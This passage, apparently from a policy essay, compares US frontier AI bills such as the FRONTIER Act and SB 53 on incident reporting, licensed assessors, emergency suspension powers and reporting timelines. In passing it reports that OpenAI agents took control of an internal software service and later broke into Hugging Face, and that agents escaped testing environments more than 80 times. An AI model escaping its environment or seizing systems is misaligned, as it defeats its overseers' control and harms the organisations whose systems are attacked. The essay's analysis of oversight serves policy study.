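Inspectors who work beside the same staff for years may become too sympathetic to them, so the nuclear commission moves its inspectors between sites. Each inspector could also leak secrets, though security clearances would reduce that risk. But nuclear inspectors can check a reactor against well-understood operating limits, while experts still disagree about which test scores indicate that an AI model is dangerous. Congress would also have to pass a law authorising the inspections.

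### What the main bill in Congress would change

The most important proposal now before Congress is U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would move most frontier AI reporting to the Commerce Department. It borrows much of its structure from SB 53 but fixes several of that law's weaknesses:

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or loss of control | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | Reportable without any harm |
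| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Quarterly, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Quarterly, or on another schedule that the Commerce Department accepts |
| Independent check on internal use | None | Licensed assessors at the largest companies |
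| Power to stop internal use | None | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |

The new definition of an incident would probably have covered the Hugging Face case before the attack began. On 5 July, OpenAI's security team found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. If that counted as loss of control, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

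The bill doesn't define loss of control, though. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis by a writer who is not a lawyer, interprets the term to cover any model that escapes its test environment, and warns that no networked environment is completely secure. California says OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so the Commerce Department might receive dozens of reports from one company. A short form for minor escapes would reduce the burden. Even a count of escapes would be useful to officials, because a rapid rise could mean models were getting better at breaking out.

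A new capability would not count as an incident under this bill either. The bill's closest equivalent to a capability alarm is its use of independent verification organisations, private assessors that the Commerce Department would license. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one and give it access to records, staff and systems, including those for internal models. The assessor would report to the department and the company simultaneously, at least every six months.

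The assessor would also have to file an extra report within seven days of deciding that new capabilities had made its earlier approval invalid. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The company would have no duty to tell the assessor about a jump in capabilities, so the assessor's knowledge of one would depend largely on how often it asked.

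The worked example of a model kept inside a company shows how much time these proposals might save. As before, the company notices the jump on day 7 and officials take a week to understand what they receive. Under the table's assumptions, the assessor checks for new capabilities once a month and needs a week to reach a conclusion.

| Arrangement | How the days add up | Day on which an official understands |
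|---|---|---|
| SB 53 summary | As before | 28 to 119, average 73 |
| FRONTIER Act assessor | Day 7, plus up to 30 days' wait, 7 to conclude, 7 to report and 7 to read | 28 to 58, average 43 |
| Scores after each major update | Tests finish on day 14, plus 7 days to write and 7 to read | 28 |
| Threshold notice within 72 hours | Day 7, plus 3 days to report and 7 to read | 17 |
| Resident inspector | Day 7, plus 7 days to understand the results | 14 |

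In the earlier example of a hostile government 90 days behind, officials had to know about the capability by day 46. A monthly assessor would meet that deadline about 60% of the time, and the quarterly summary about 20%. The last three arrangements would always meet it, as long as the company noticed the jump within a week.

One reasonable objection to creating an industry of private assessors is that companies would pay the organisations that judge them, as they do with financial auditors, and might prefer a lenient one. The bill's safeguards against this are conflict-of-interest rules, government licences and a yearly review of the assessors' independence. Another objection, from the Institute for Security and Technology, is that with so few frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from nothing.

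The institute also explains why government testing would need enough staff. The framework it reviewed would require CAISI to test models before release, but a developer could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The mandatory test would give little protection if CAISI had too few staff to finish on time.

The assessor requirement applies only to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period would have to send quarterly summaries. A well-funded laboratory that sold almost nothing would have to report incidents but not send the summaries, even though it would be especially likely to keep its best model to itself.

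### The power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would address the decision delay by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, where the department would have to justify the order with evidence. Later orders could last 90 days at a time, and breaking one could cost up to $10 million a day.

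In exchange, this procedure would become the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds. This would protect companies from improvised measures like the export control order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, but it would also take away some of the government's flexibility to respond to dangers that are serious and not yet imminent.

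With the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, instead want developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Legisletter's *S. 2938* says that the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the testing programme and that companies could be fined at least $1 million a day. But Kwon and Casper point out that the bill has no means of enforcement against purely internal use.

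Anthropic has proposed lighter rules. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 framework, would require regular public risk reports and at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of them. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence under this bill, and that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Going to court first would protect companies from political interference, but it would lengthen the delay before a decision when speed mattered most.

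Anthropic's chief executive went further the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation that would put evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. The evaluators could learn of a jump almost as soon as the staff did, but officials would benefit only if the evaluators were free to report to them. The same condition applies to the auditors that six companies have promised the White House they will hire by 31 December.

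Amodei also suggests that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would make the delay in informing officials less harmful, because the new model could not speed up research in the meantime, but it would not get information to them any sooner. If the wait began on day 7 in the worked example, California would have about a 43% chance of understanding the quarterly summary before a 60-day wait ended, and about a 76% chance before a 90-day wait ended. But foreign competitors might not wait, which is a good reason to combine the rule with faster reporting and keep the pause short.

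### The prospects for a federal law

The FRONTIER Act has support from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in September. It will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes first, so its supporters will probably have to introduce it again.

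Democrats will then control both chambers. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have joined calls for AI legislation and could push a bill through Congress, though the White House might resist. President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

The bill's treatment of state laws may cause as much trouble as its demands on companies. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. State attorneys general could ask to receive the federal reports instead. In June, when the bill was still a discussion draft, Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, as calling federal pre-emption a "non-starter". It is unclear whether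 "new" duties would include those already in SB 53. If they did, California could lose its internal-use summaries before the federal replacement was working.

That replacement would take time to build. If the president signed the bill unchanged on 1 July 2027, the Commerce Department would have until 28 December to set up its reporting system and write the rules for assessors. If it licensed the first assessor that day, the largest companies would have another year to hire one, and the first assessment might not arrive until June 2029. The emergency powers would apply as soon as the bill became law. For at least the first few months, the Secretary of Commerce could therefore order a company to stop using a model but would have no regular reports to use in judging when such an order was necessary.
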